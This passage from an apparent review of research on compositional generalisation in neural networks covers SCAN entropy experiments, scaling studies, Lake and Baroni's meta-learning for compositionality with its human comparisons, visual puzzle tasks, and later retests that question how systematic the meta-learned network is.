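In one experiment, the training data left one verb out of the first half of commands joined by "and". If the verb is "jump", training includes commands like "walk twice and jump left" but never "jump left and walk twice". The other seven verbs appear equally often in the first half. In the test, the first half always contains "jump". In commands joined by "after", "jump" is instead left out of the second half in training and always appears there in the test, so training does include some commands with "jump" in the first half.

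The researchers varied the verbs in the second half during training and measured their entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the eight verbs, and p(v) is the share of second halves that contain verb v. If every second half contains "jump", the entropy is 0 bits. If all eight verbs are equally common, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When "jump" fills half of the second halves and the other seven verbs share the rest, each of the seven has a share of 1/14, and the entropy is

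H = ½ log₂ 2 + 7 × (1/14) × log₂ 14 ≈ 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 bits

At 0 bits, "jump" appears in every command. If "and" were the only joining word, "jump" and "and" would always occur together, and no learner could tell which part of the answer came from which word. Wold and colleagues therefore kept both "and" and "after".

They raised the entropy in two ways. In the first, they gradually shifted probability from "jump" to the other seven verbs, so all eight appeared at every entropy level above 0. At 2 bits, "jump" fills about 63% of the second halves and each of the others about 5%. In the second, they added verbs one at a time and gave them equal shares, so 1 bit corresponds to two verbs and 2 bits to four.

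They tested a transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, which processes a sentence through sliding windows of a few words. All three generalised well near 3 bits and badly at 1 bit. In between, the way of raising the entropy mattered:

- With all eight verbs present, the transformer was more accurate than the other two networks at every level, and was already close to 100% at 2 bits.
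- With verbs added one at a time, the transformer scored only about 80% at 2 bits. The three networks did about equally well, and the convolutional network was slightly ahead on average.
- The equivariant network of Gordon and colleagues, which has the interchangeability of verbs built in, solved the task at every level, including 0 bits.

The transformer could learn from a few examples of a verb in the second half, but did less well with verbs that never appeared there. Training on 3,000, 4,000 or 6,000 different commands at the same entropy gave similar accuracy, and larger networks did no better. Entropy therefore explains the results better than the amount of data does.

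Entropy is only one aspect of variety, and Wold and colleagues measured it for verbs in a single position of a very small language. Calculating it also requires knowing exactly how often each part occurs in each position, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

### New sequences that do a familiar job

A model can reach high accuracy on unseen combinations without combining the parts. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. The input lists the functions and then the string. Direct models learn to write only the final result, while step-by-step models also write the result after each function. The test uses the same functions in sequences that did not occur in training.

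In one dataset, each of the six functions replaces every letter with another according to a fixed random table. The direct models learned the training sequences of functions perfectly and got 90–100% of new strings right for those sequences. On new sequences, they scored 0%, whether the sequences had two functions or six.

The other dataset uses more ordinary functions, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or finding the most frequent letter. On this dataset, the direct models often got new sequences right, especially longer ones.

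Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by what they call composition equivalence. Two sequences of functions are equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For example, if a string's most frequent letter is a vowel, keeping only the vowels, then finding the most frequent letter, then sorting gives the same result as finding the most frequent letter, then sorting, then keeping only the vowels. A model trained on one of these sequences can answer correctly for the other by reusing what it learned, without working out the effect of each function in turn.

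Adding a do-nothing function to the letter-replacement dataset confirmed this. "Replace, do nothing, replace" now had the same effect as "do nothing, replace, replace", and accuracy on new sequences rose from zero to nearly perfect.

For the ordinary operations, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of the direct model |
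|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

These figures depend on a generous definition of equivalence. The researchers linked two sequences if their outputs matched on as little as 1% of the sample strings, and kept whole groups of linked sequences together. When they required a match on 95%, the direct model scored 84% on test sequences without an equivalent in training. They attribute this to partial matches that the stricter rule excludes. This is plausible, but it means that the model could do more than reuse a single known function, by putting together answers from sequences whose outputs only sometimes matched. The letter-replacement result is cleaner because the researchers found no two sequences that computed the same function.

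Their second factor, module coverage, is the extent to which each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same other functions, in training and in the test. For positions, they measure the gap as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

where k is the length of the sequence, Tⱼ is the function in position j, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The missing "jump" in Wold and colleagues' experiment is an extreme gap of this sort. Accuracy fell steadily as the gap in positions grew, for both direct and step-by-step models.

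In other respects, the step-by-step models did much better. They were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, including the letter replacements on which the direct models scored zero. A step-by-step model only has to apply one familiar function at a time to the string it has just written. The models still failed on much longer or shorter sequences, where functions appeared in unfamiliar positions. On the ordinary operations, they sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate answers, which suggests that they too had learned shortcuts.

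Pruthi and colleagues found similar effects when they fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion weights, to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy improved substantially on tasks for which the fine-tuning data included other programs, but only slightly on tasks left out of the data. They could not control what else the programs for the same task had in common, so this evidence is weaker than that from the small experiments.

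Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test sequence should count as new only if its overall function is new. This is a good rule for direct models, but it is unclear how far the zero scores apply to SCAN. The answer to "jump twice and walk" is JUMP JUMP WALK, which shows separately what each half of the command contributes, so a network that writes it one action at a time is in some ways closer to a step-by-step model than to a direct one.

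### Conditions for learning from scale

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) make the most general argument for varied data. They used multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, with no attention and no special design for combining parts.

Each task in their main experiment combines a few modules, which are tables of weights, from a larger set. Multiplying each table by a number between 0.5 and 1 and adding the results gives the weights of a small network, which the perceptron has to learn to imitate. If there are M modules and each task combines up to K of them, the number of possible combinations grows roughly as M to the power K, so a training set can't keep covering them all as M and K grow.

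The perceptrons did better on unseen combinations as the number of training tasks and the size of the network grew. The number of training tasks they needed also grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the largest networks predicted the outputs of unseen tasks almost perfectly. This held whether the input named the modules in a sentence, listed their weights or only gave examples of the task. Success depended on four conditions:

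- Every module occurs somewhere in the training tasks.
- No group of modules occurs only with other members of the group. If A appears only with B, and C only with D, the training data fit several different ways of combining A with C, and Redhardt and colleagues proved that no learner can be sure to choose the right one.
- No module is too rare. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones caused a noticeable drop in accuracy.
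- There are enough training tasks, and the network is large enough.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a perceptron can imitate any task of this type to within an error of ε with a number of units that grows in proportion to 1/√ε + M, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. As the number of modules grows, the general solution therefore comes to need far fewer units than memorising, which may be why larger and more varied training sets favour it.

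Like the hand-written program for COGS, the theorem shows that a solution exists, not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues cite evidence that training tends to find simple solutions, but they leave open under what conditions it must find this one.

Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalise better, which seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues' finding that larger networks overfitted. The training data are a likely reason for the difference. Redhardt and colleagues generated new data throughout training, whereas SCAN's training set has about 13,000 commands, few enough for a large network to memorise.

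### Systematic, or an easier test?

An objection to all these results is that varied training data bring the training set closer to the test, so the network needs less systematicity to pass. This is true of the direct models of Pruthi and colleagues, which succeeded mainly when the test repeated functions covered in training. It is not true of the experiment with added verbs, where "jump" still appeared once on its own in training and every test command put it in a new position. The network saw more examples of other verbs, but had to generalise from them to "jump".

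We can't tell from compound divergence which kind of change has taken place. Moisio and colleagues kept the test set fixed and added more varied structures to the training set. This raised compound divergence, because the training set now contained many combinations absent from the test set, but the networks generalised better. In earlier experiments by Keysers and colleagues, higher divergence went with lower accuracy. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the measure is "too vague" to be a general test of how compositional a split is.

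Adding verbs also makes the "jump" split more like ordinary word learning, since a person who hears a new verb already knows many others. The networks still needed many added verbs to generalise.

Hadley's strong systematicity requires a learner to generalise even when a significant fraction of the words are missing from positions they could occupy, because people learn grammar from very incomplete evidence. Wold and colleagues' networks did well when one verb was missing from one position and the rest were spread evenly. They did badly at 1 bit, where the other verbs were also rare or missing in the second half, and Wold and colleagues count this as a failure to meet Hadley's requirement. The equivariant network passed at every level, so the task was possible.

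Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded an explanation of why minds are always systematic. Varied data could be part of the answer if ordinary language reliably provided enough variety, but this is far from certain. Most words in any large collection of text are rare, and both Patel and colleagues and Redhardt and colleagues found that rare parts caused problems. Redhardt and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which real-world training sets would meet their conditions. Wold and colleagues leave open whether a network can succeed at low entropy without a built-in assumption about verbs, or a training method that supplies one, such as Lake and Baroni's practice on many small invented languages.

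## Meta-learning for compositionality: a network and people given the same invented language

The original studies of SCAN and COGS tested networks but not people, so their scores don't show how the networks compare with humans. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave people and a transformer the same invented language to learn from a handful of examples. They had trained the transformer with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), in which a network practises on a long series of small learning tasks, each with its own language, so that it becomes better at learning a new one. Lake and Baroni concluded that their network generalised as systematically as people do, and that this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

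### A language of seven words

An instruction in the language is a string of nonce words, and its meaning is a row of coloured circles. Four words stand for one circle each: "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue and "zup" is yellow. The other three words are functions. "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times. "Blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it. "Kiki" swaps everything before it with everything after it.

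Lake and Baroni write these meanings as rewrite rules and call the full set an interpretation grammar. The rules for the three functions are:

- ⟦u₁ fep⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧
- ⟦u₁ blicket u₂⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₂⟧ ⟦u₁⟧
- ⟦x₁ kiki x₂⟧ → ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧

Double brackets mark words that still need interpreting. The letter u stands for a single colour word, and x for any string of one or more words. A rule applies only if it matches everything inside a pair of brackets.

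The instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug" shows how the rules work together. The "blicket" rule cannot apply to the whole string, because it allows only one word on each side. The "kiki" rule can, with "wif blicket dax" as x₁ and "lug" as x₂:

1. ⟦wif blicket dax kiki lug⟧ → ⟦lug⟧ ⟦wif blicket dax⟧
2. ⟦lug⟧ ⟦wif blicket dax⟧ → BLUE ⟦wif⟧ ⟦dax⟧ ⟦wif⟧
3. BLUE ⟦wif⟧ ⟦dax⟧ ⟦wif⟧ → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN

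A learner who knew only what each function does might have applied "kiki" to "dax" and "lug" first. Participants could rule this out because they had studied the instruction with its output. It was one of 14 study instructions, which were the four colour words, two examples of each function, and four instructions that combined two functions.

"Zup" appeared in the study instructions only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN, but all ten queries contained it. The easiest, such as "zup fep", applied one function to it. The hardest was "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", for which the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. Two queries required six circles, although no study instruction produced more than four.

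### What people answered

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded five who failed attention checks. Each participant got a different random pairing of words with colours and functions. Participants learned one function at a time and then saw all 14 study instructions together. The examples stayed on screen during the test, so nobody had to rely on memory. Two of the six colours in the palette were unused, which made it harder to find an answer by elimination.

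The 25 remaining participants answered 80.7% of the queries exactly right. Someone who knew that an answer had two circles but guessed their colours would be right 2.8% of the time. On queries with outputs longer than any they had studied, the participants got 72.5% right. These figures leave out the 13% of answers that came from stages in which the participant had failed to reproduce the study examples after three rounds of practice. Leaving them out is appropriate for testing how people generalise from examples they have learned, but it somewhat overstates how well people learn the language.

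Some mistakes were much more common than others. In 24.4% of all errors, the participant gave one circle for each word, as if the functions were colours too. Participants also sometimes kept the circles in the same order as the words, for example by answering "zup kiki dax" with YELLOW RED instead of RED YELLOW. This mistake, which Lake and Baroni call iconic concatenation, accounted for 23.3% of the errors on queries with "kiki". Linguists have observed both tendencies in people learning natural languages.

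The human results first appeared in a conference paper by Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. It contrasted the handful of examples that participants received with the thousands in the usual benchmarks for sequence-to-sequence models.

### Guesses without any examples

The errors suggested that people bring expectations to a new language. To observe these expectations directly, Lake and Baroni asked a different group of 29 people to guess the outputs of seven instructions made from five unknown words, such as "fep", "fep fep", "fep wif" and "fep dax kiki". They gave the participants no examples and told them that several answers were reasonable. Participants could see and edit all their answers together, which let them keep the meanings consistent.

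The answers followed three biases:

- One-to-one: 18 of the 29 participants (62.1%) gave one circle for each word.
- Iconic concatenation: 23 (79.3%) kept the circles in the order of the words.
- Mutual exclusivity: 27 (93.1%) gave every instruction a different output. This is related to children's tendency to assume that a new word does not mean the same as one they already know.

Seventeen people followed all three biases. These biases often help a learner, because a person who expects each word to contribute its own meaning, in order, already assumes a simple compositional language. But they also lead to mistakes when a language has words like "kiki".

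A third experiment, with 22 people, showed that the biases depend on context. The participants saw a few examples and then interpreted one new instruction. Overall, 68.2% of answers followed mutual exclusivity, but people relied on it less when the examples contradicted it and when they had six colours to choose from instead of two. When they had to choose between mutual exclusivity and the one-to-one bias, they split evenly. Iconic concatenation was more consistent, at 93.9%, although no example showed how to join words together.

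### Practice on 100,000 languages

An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model learns one language and stores the meanings of its words in its weights. In meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), the meanings change from one training episode to the next, so the weights cannot usefully store them. "Dax" might mean a red circle in one episode and a function that reverses its arguments in another. The network has to work out the meanings each time from the examples in its input, which is in-context learning.

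Lake and Baroni generated the training data with a program that writes random interpretation grammars, each with four colour words and three functions. The program gives every function one or two arguments, decides whether each argument must be a single word or can be any string, and writes a random pattern of up to eight arguments as the output. One such rule is ⟦u₁ lug x₁⟧ → ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧. Each grammar then produces an episode of 14 study examples and 10 queries, with at most eight words in an instruction and eight circles in an output. The training set contained 100,000 episodes.

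The network reads a query and all the study examples as one long string and writes an answer to the query. It never sees the rules. Training adjusts its weights, θ, to increase the probability of the target answer:

p_θ(answer | study examples, query)

At test time the network's weights are frozen, and it is given the same language that the human participants learned. Lake and Baroni had excluded this grammar from the training episodes, including versions with the words and colours reassigned.

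They made two additions to this scheme. The first was a copying task, in which every study instruction also served as a query, so the network practised finding an instruction among its examples and reproducing its output. When Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained the same kind of transformer without the copying task, accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%.

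The targets also included human-like errors, because the aim was to model people rather than a perfect rule-follower. The target was the correct answer in 80% of cases, a share chosen to match the human score. In the other 20%, the program picked one of two procedures with equal probability. One translated each word of the query into a single circle. The other applied the rules but gave each two-argument function an even chance of having its arguments reversed.

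The network is small and has a standard design, with three encoder layers and three decoder layers, eight attention heads in each layer, and about 1.4 million weights. Nothing in the design refers to grammar, parts or rules. The grammar comes from the program that writes the episodes, which is a symbolic system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The experiment therefore tests whether a standard network can learn systematic behaviour from rule-generated data, but not whether it could do so from less tidy data.

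### How close the network came

Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times from different starting points. When it gave its most probable answer to each query, it averaged 92.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and the best run scored 100%. People averaged 80.7%, and GPT-4's best score on the same task was 58%. On 200 validation episodes with other new grammars, the network averaged 95.3%.

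The published comparison with people uses the best run. The average across runs is a fairer measure of the method, because not every run trained successfully. A typical run still did better than a typical person.

To compare the patterns of answers, Lake and Baroni drew random answers from the best run in proportion to the probability it gave them:

| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
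| Correct on longer outputs | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One-to-one errors, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Iconic concatenation, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similar rates of correct answers are weak evidence that the network resembles people, because a fifth of its training targets were errors, a proportion the researchers had set from the human data. The kinds of error match less well. More than half of the network's mistakes were one-to-one translations, about the share in its training targets, while people made many other mistakes. A more independent result is that queries that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries, even though the network had no information about which queries people find difficult.

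The score on longer outputs does not show that the network can write answers longer than any it has practised. The six-circle answers were longer than any in the study examples, and people can also go beyond their examples in this way, but the network had practised on outputs of up to eight circles in other episodes.

Lake and Baroni also tested the network on 26 rules that no training episode had used. One rule, for a function word written between two colour words, produced the second colour's circle three times, then the first colour's circle once, and then repeated those four circles. The three best networks got over 99% of the queries right, so they were not just choosing from a memorised list of functions. However, the queries were simple, because each applied one new rule to single colour words, and every rule arranged its arguments in a way similar to those in training.

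### Predicting individual answers

Lake and Baroni compared how well several models predict people's answers, including their mistakes. A model that gave only correct answers would fail to predict about one answer in five. They therefore had each model assign a probability to every answer that participants gave, and added up the logarithms of these probabilities. This sum, the log-likelihood, is always negative here, and is closer to zero for a better model.

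A model that followed the rules perfectly would give a human error a probability of zero, and its log-likelihood would be minus infinity. To avoid this, every model includes a rate of random lapses, λ, fitted to the human data:

P(s) = (1 − λ) P_M(s) + λ/7

P_M(s) is the model's probability for the next symbol s, and seven is the number of possible symbols, which are six colours and a sign that ends the answer. If λ is 0.07, a symbol with a P_M(s) of 0 still gets a probability of 0.01, and one with a P_M(s) of 1 gets 0.94.

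| Model | Log-likelihood, learning from 14 examples | Log-likelihood, guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every symbol at random | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| MLC, trained only to copy | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Correct rules with random lapses | −538.8 | not tested |
| MLC, trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Rules with human-like biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
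| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, trained on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

For the first task, Lake and Baroni counted one model as better than another only if it led by at least 8 points, meaning it made the whole set of human answers roughly 3,000 times as probable or more.

The ordinary transformer had the same design as the MLC network, but it learned from the 14 study instructions by adjusting its weights. It got none of the queries right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used the test queries to choose when to stop training. Fourteen examples are very few for a network trained from scratch. Training it first on all the MLC episodes, without study examples in the input, did not improve its accuracy. This is expected, because the words change meaning between episodes and the input did not show what they meant in the current one. The network trained only to copy had the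 study examples but no practice in combining them, and it predicted people's answers worse than the ordinary transformer did. The gains in the table therefore come from practice in generalising rather than from the network's design or from having examples in the input.

A symbolic model given the correct grammar and the same kinds of error as MLC's training targets did as well as MLC on the first task. Lake and Baroni found this unsurprising because both models were built on the same assumptions about errors. The symbolic model had a large advantage, however, because MLC had to infer the grammar from 14 examples.

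On the task without examples, MLC did much better than the symbolic model. Lake and Baroni trained the network on the answers of 23 or 24 participants and tested it on the remaining five or six. Each episode used one person's answers, with the words and colours randomly changed, and split them into study examples and queries. The most common human pattern, which follows all three biases, appeared in 65% of the network's answer sets. The symbolic model could not adjust to patterns beyond the three biases built into it. The result shows that a network can learn human preferences from some people's answers and apply them to new people. The MLC network trained only on correct answers did worse than the symbolic model here, so the result does not show that practice at composition gives rise to such preferences.

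### The same method on SCAN and COGS

SCAN and COGS each have one fixed language, so Lake and Baroni had to make a series of languages out of the training set. For each SCAN episode, they drew ten study examples and two queries from the training commands, then shuffled the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right". "Walk" might mean JUMP in one episode and RTURN in the next. They kept the meanings of words such as "twice" and "and" fixed, so the network could store them in its weights. At test time all words had their usual meanings, and one study example paired "jump" with JUMP.

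For COGS, they shuffled meanings within four word classes: common nouns, names, verbs like "give", and infinitives. They also occasionally let common nouns and names replace each other, because the test requires networks to treat both as noun phrases.

The table shows error rates, averaged over five runs, for MLC and for a transformer of the same design that trained in the ordinary way:

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
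|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new sentences like those in training | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| COGS, 18 lexical types | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The change on "jump" is large, but shuffling also alters the training data. When "jump" is swapped with "walk", the training command "walk twice" becomes "jump twice", with whatever meaning "jump" has in that episode. The network therefore sees "jump" in combinations throughout training, and only the pairing of those combinations with the action JUMP is new in the test. As with Andreas's GECA, part of the generalisation comes from how the data are prepared.

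The researchers also had to decide which words to shuffle. MLC needs less prior information than the equivariant networks, because it is given only the classes of words and actions and must learn from the study examples which word goes with which action. Lake and Baroni argue that a learner could discover such classes from the contexts in which words appear. That is plausible for nouns and verbs, but in these experiments the researchers supplied the classes.

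On COGS the improvement is smaller, because the ordinary transformer already scored about 94% on the lexical types. MLC brought no improvement on structure, getting every item wrong in SCAN's length split and in the three structural types of COGS. Shuffling words gives practice in using a known word in a new place, but it never produces a longer output or a new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni describe these errors as failures of productivity rather than systematicity. That description fits longer outputs and deeper nesting, but not the subject modifiers in COGS, because a sentence like "The cake on the table burned" is no longer or deeper than the training sentences.

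### Where the method stops

Lake and Baroni state the method's main limit: it works when a new episode is in-distribution with respect to the training episodes, even if the queries are out-of-distribution with respect to the study examples in that episode. For example, "zup fep kiki lug" is new within its episode, where the study examples contain "zup" only on its own, but the network has been trained thousands of times to apply functions to words it has just met. That training would not prepare it for a new kind of episode, such as one where functions work differently or outputs are far longer than eight circles.

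The third human experiment shows this limit on a small scale. People relaxed mutual exclusivity when the examples contradicted it, but the network trained on both earlier tasks followed it in 98.0% of its answers. The network kept words and circles in the same order in only 66.7% of answers, compared with 93.9% for people, because its training had included few words that stood for several circles, as some did in these items. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on the participants' answers from this experiment, it reproduced the human pattern almost exactly, with 68.6% of its answers following mutual exclusivity. They concluded that the method can capture such subtleties, but that the network must train on the kinds of generalisation it will have to make.

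The network also cannot produce a symbol that was not in its vocabulary during training, and Lake and Baroni did not test it on the full complexity of natural language. Willkomm and colleagues, and Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, have since reported retests that cast doubt on how systematic it is, even on problems close to its training.

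Within this limit, a 1.4-million-weight transformer that outperforms people is strong evidence that a standard network can learn to combine familiar parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why all minds are systematic, and MLC offers at most the outline of an answer, which is that people are systematic because they have practised. A full answer would also have to explain where the practice comes from and why everybody gets enough of it.

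### Incentives and practice

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, turn this outline into a general argument that networks often fail at something because their training never rewarded them for doing it. The usual SCAN training rewards a network only for reproducing the training commands, so the network has no incentive to prepare for new combinations such as "jump twice" and no opportunity to practise them. Researchers who then test it on that ability underestimate what networks can learn.

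The argument covers three other long-standing criticisms of neural networks. The first is that they forget. A network that learns to classify animals and then written characters tends to lose the first skill, and Irie and Lake point out that the second stage of training takes no account of animals. Irie and others trained a network on many episodes, each containing several tasks in a row followed by queries about all of them. This rewarded the network for remembering, and it then succeeded on a standard test on which hand-designed methods had failed. The other two criticisms are that networks need too many examples to learn a new concept and that they cannot reason in several steps. Irie and Lake trace these to the same cause and describe the same remedy of training on examples of the desired behaviour.

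The usual alternative is to build the ability into the network, as equivariant networks do by treating verbs as interchangeable. Irie and Lake object that a built-in assumption often captures what the designer wants only indirectly or ineffectively, whereas practice trains the network directly for the desired behaviour. Results on SCAN and COGS give this objection mixed support. MLC solved "around right" and "jump" with a single procedure, while the equivariant network of Gordon and colleagues did less well on "around right". But a parser with built-in operations handled the structural types of COGS, on which MLC scored zero.

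Irie and Lake think that ordinary text can provide some practice in composing with new words, without any researcher designing it. When a web page introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations, a language model predicts the text better if it learns the term from context and composes with it at once. This would help explain how large language models gain some ability to generalise by learning to predict the next word. Irie and Lake add that such models are trained on trillions of words, while children learn to speak from millions.

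They admit that practice helps only with problems similar to those practised. Training a network to generalise across very different kinds of problem remains an open challenge, and would need something like a further level of meta-learning. They also admit that someone has to invent the episodes, which usually takes ingenuity.

The account of human learning is the least certain part. Lake and Baroni concede that no child trains on thousands of artificial grammars, but find it plausible that children improve their skills by using new words in new combinations. They cite studies in which preschool children combined functions but nine-month-old infants did not, and others in which children became better at learning words as they grew older. These findings fit the idea, but maturation alone could also explain them. A direct test would be to train a network on episodes that resemble a child's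 experience in kind and amount, but Irie and Lake knew of no successful attempt.

### Visual puzzles

If practice is what matters, it should also work outside language. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compositional-ARC* with puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where the solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

Their grids have ten rows and ten columns and contain one or two objects. An object can move, rotate, flip, grow or change colour, depending on its shape, its colour, and whether a particular second object is present. In one episode, for instance, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects grow to the left when the second object is present. These links between features and changes correspond to the words in Lake and Baroni's language,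 and they differ from episode to episode.

The network sees twelve study examples, six with one feature and six with two. The query object has all three features, so the network has to work out and combine three changes that it has seen only singly or in pairs. Five kinds of change give ten possible sets of three, and Mondorf and colleagues tested the network on sets it had not seen in training. It had trained on nearly 83,000 episodes that included the added copying task but no human-like errors.

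The network, which has 5.7 million weights, predicted every cell of the grid correctly for 86.7% of the queries, averaged over four ways of dividing the sets between training and test. On the first division it scored 78.3%. An eight-billion-weight language model that had won a 2024 competition on the original puzzles scored about the same after further training on each test episode's study examples, but 0.7% without it. General-purpose language models from early 2025 scored below 3%, but they had not practised on puzzles of this form, so the comparison is mostly evidence that practice helps. When Mondorf and colleagues allowed more directions of movement and growth and more colours, their network still scored 88.1%.

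They then removed parts of the procedure to see what the result depended on, and averaged the scores over the same four divisions:

| Training procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.7% |
| Without study examples of single features | 75.3% |
| Without the copying task | 69.1% |
| Without study examples of paired features | 21.0% |

Removing the paired examples hurt the network's performance by far the most. A learner who knows what each of the three features does, and that their effects add up, should not need to see them in pairs. But without the pairs, the network usually failed, because it had to combine all three changes itself instead of adding one to a combination it had already seen. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that going straight from single changes to three at once is more complex. The score also varied widely between the four divisions, with a standard deviation of 19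 points, so some sets of changes must have been much easier to combine than others.

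## Retests of the meta-learned network

Lake and Baroni based their claim on high scores in new episodes, but the same program generated both those episodes and the training episodes. The network could have scored well by learning the kinds of rule that this program generates, without learning to infer rules in general. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart in three studies, by Goodale and Mascarenhas, Woydt and colleagues, and Willkomm and colleagues. Five of the six researchers on the Willkomm study also worked on the Woydt study.

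### Familiar rules in the validation episodes

Woydt and colleagues checked how new the grammars in the 200 validation episodes were. They compared only what the three functions in each grammar do, ignoring the choice of words and colours. In 179 episodes, the same three functions had already occurred together in at least one of the 100,000 training episodes. Willkomm and colleagues later repeated the count and got 178. Of the other 22 grammars, 21 combined functions that had occurred separately in training, and one had a function of a new form.

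So much overlap is unsurprising, because the program mostly writes short rules. Even within the training set, 84% of the grammars share all three functions with at least one other. The overlap doesn't prove that the network memorised anything, since it still had to work out which word stood for which function. But it means that a high score on these episodes is evidence that the network can learn new word meanings rather than new rules. This objection applies less to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni kept the grammar that people learned out of the training set.

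Woydt and colleagues also ran one of the released networks on all 200 episodes and sampled ten answers to each query. The three worst episodes scored 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, "fep" doubles whatever comes before it and "gazzer" triples it. The study examples show "gazzer" several times but "fep" only once, in an instruction where a colour word followed by "gazzer fep" produces six circles. This is enough to work out what "fep" means, because "gazzer" turns one circle into three and "fep" must then double them to make six. The network still often treated "fep" as a tripling word.

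Woydt and colleagues argue that a person would at least suspect that two different words had different meanings. This fits the mutual exclusivity bias that people had shown when guessing without examples.

Sampling generally lowers scores because it sometimes picks answers to which the network assigns a low probability. For the released network trained with human-like errors, accuracy over all episodes falls from 95.7% with the most probable answers to 83.8% with sampled ones. But on this episode, all five networks that Willkomm and colleagues tried, including one trained only on correct answers, scored between 37% and 42%.

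Woydt and colleagues distinguish erratic mistakes from those a learner makes by consistently applying a misunderstood rule, which is still systematic behaviour. They found signs of both in the network's answers. In one episode, a function puts the single word after it between two copies of whatever comes before. The network usually put the next two words there instead, which is a consistent misreading, but some of its other answers had the wrong colours or the wrong number of repetitions.

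### New queries in the language that people learned

Goodale and Mascarenhas reused the seven-word language from the human experiment. They tested the released network trained only on correct answers, which had generalised best. They kept the 14 study instructions, generated 100 new queries at random, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

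One failure involves very little novelty. In the words this report uses for the language, the query is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". "Fep" turns "zup" into three yellow circles, "dax blicket zup" is RED YELLOW RED, and "kiki" swaps the two halves, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network gave this answer in only 46% of the assignments, although it succeeded on "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs only in its first word.

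Some of the wrong answers follow from a different grouping of the words, in which "blicket" applies to everything after it. Counting these as correct would raise the score to 70%. Brenden Lake suggested by email that the order of the study instructions might be causing the errors. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them, the score rose from 46% to 64%, or 86% with the alternative grouping. With the original order, the network scored 62% when "zup" was green and 16% when it was yellow, although neither the order of the examples nor the choice of colour has any bearing on the rules.

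Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "fep" repeats a circle. The network could learn to repeat it two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but could not learn to repeat it nine times or to leave a single circle unchanged. With these two meanings, it even failed to reproduce study examples included in its input. All the functions in its training had produced between two and eight symbols. Another network, retrained without functions that produce four symbols, could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, even though its training included shorter and longer outputs.

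Goodale and Mascarenhas would be surprised if people had the same gap at four, but they did not test people. They think those who claim that the network generalises as people do should run that test.

### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues published the most thorough retest in November 2026. They rank the evidence that a network could offer for compositional ability on three levels:

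- Benchmark evidence is high accuracy on new items from the same source as the training data.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing one property of the test at a time, such as the length of a query or the position of a function word, and checking whether the network still applies the rules.
- Grammar-level evidence would require researchers to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and show that it accounts for the network's answers.

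They tested only the first two levels. Failures at the behavioural level can show that a network does not apply rules systematically, but success there could not prove that it does. Vegner and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representation.

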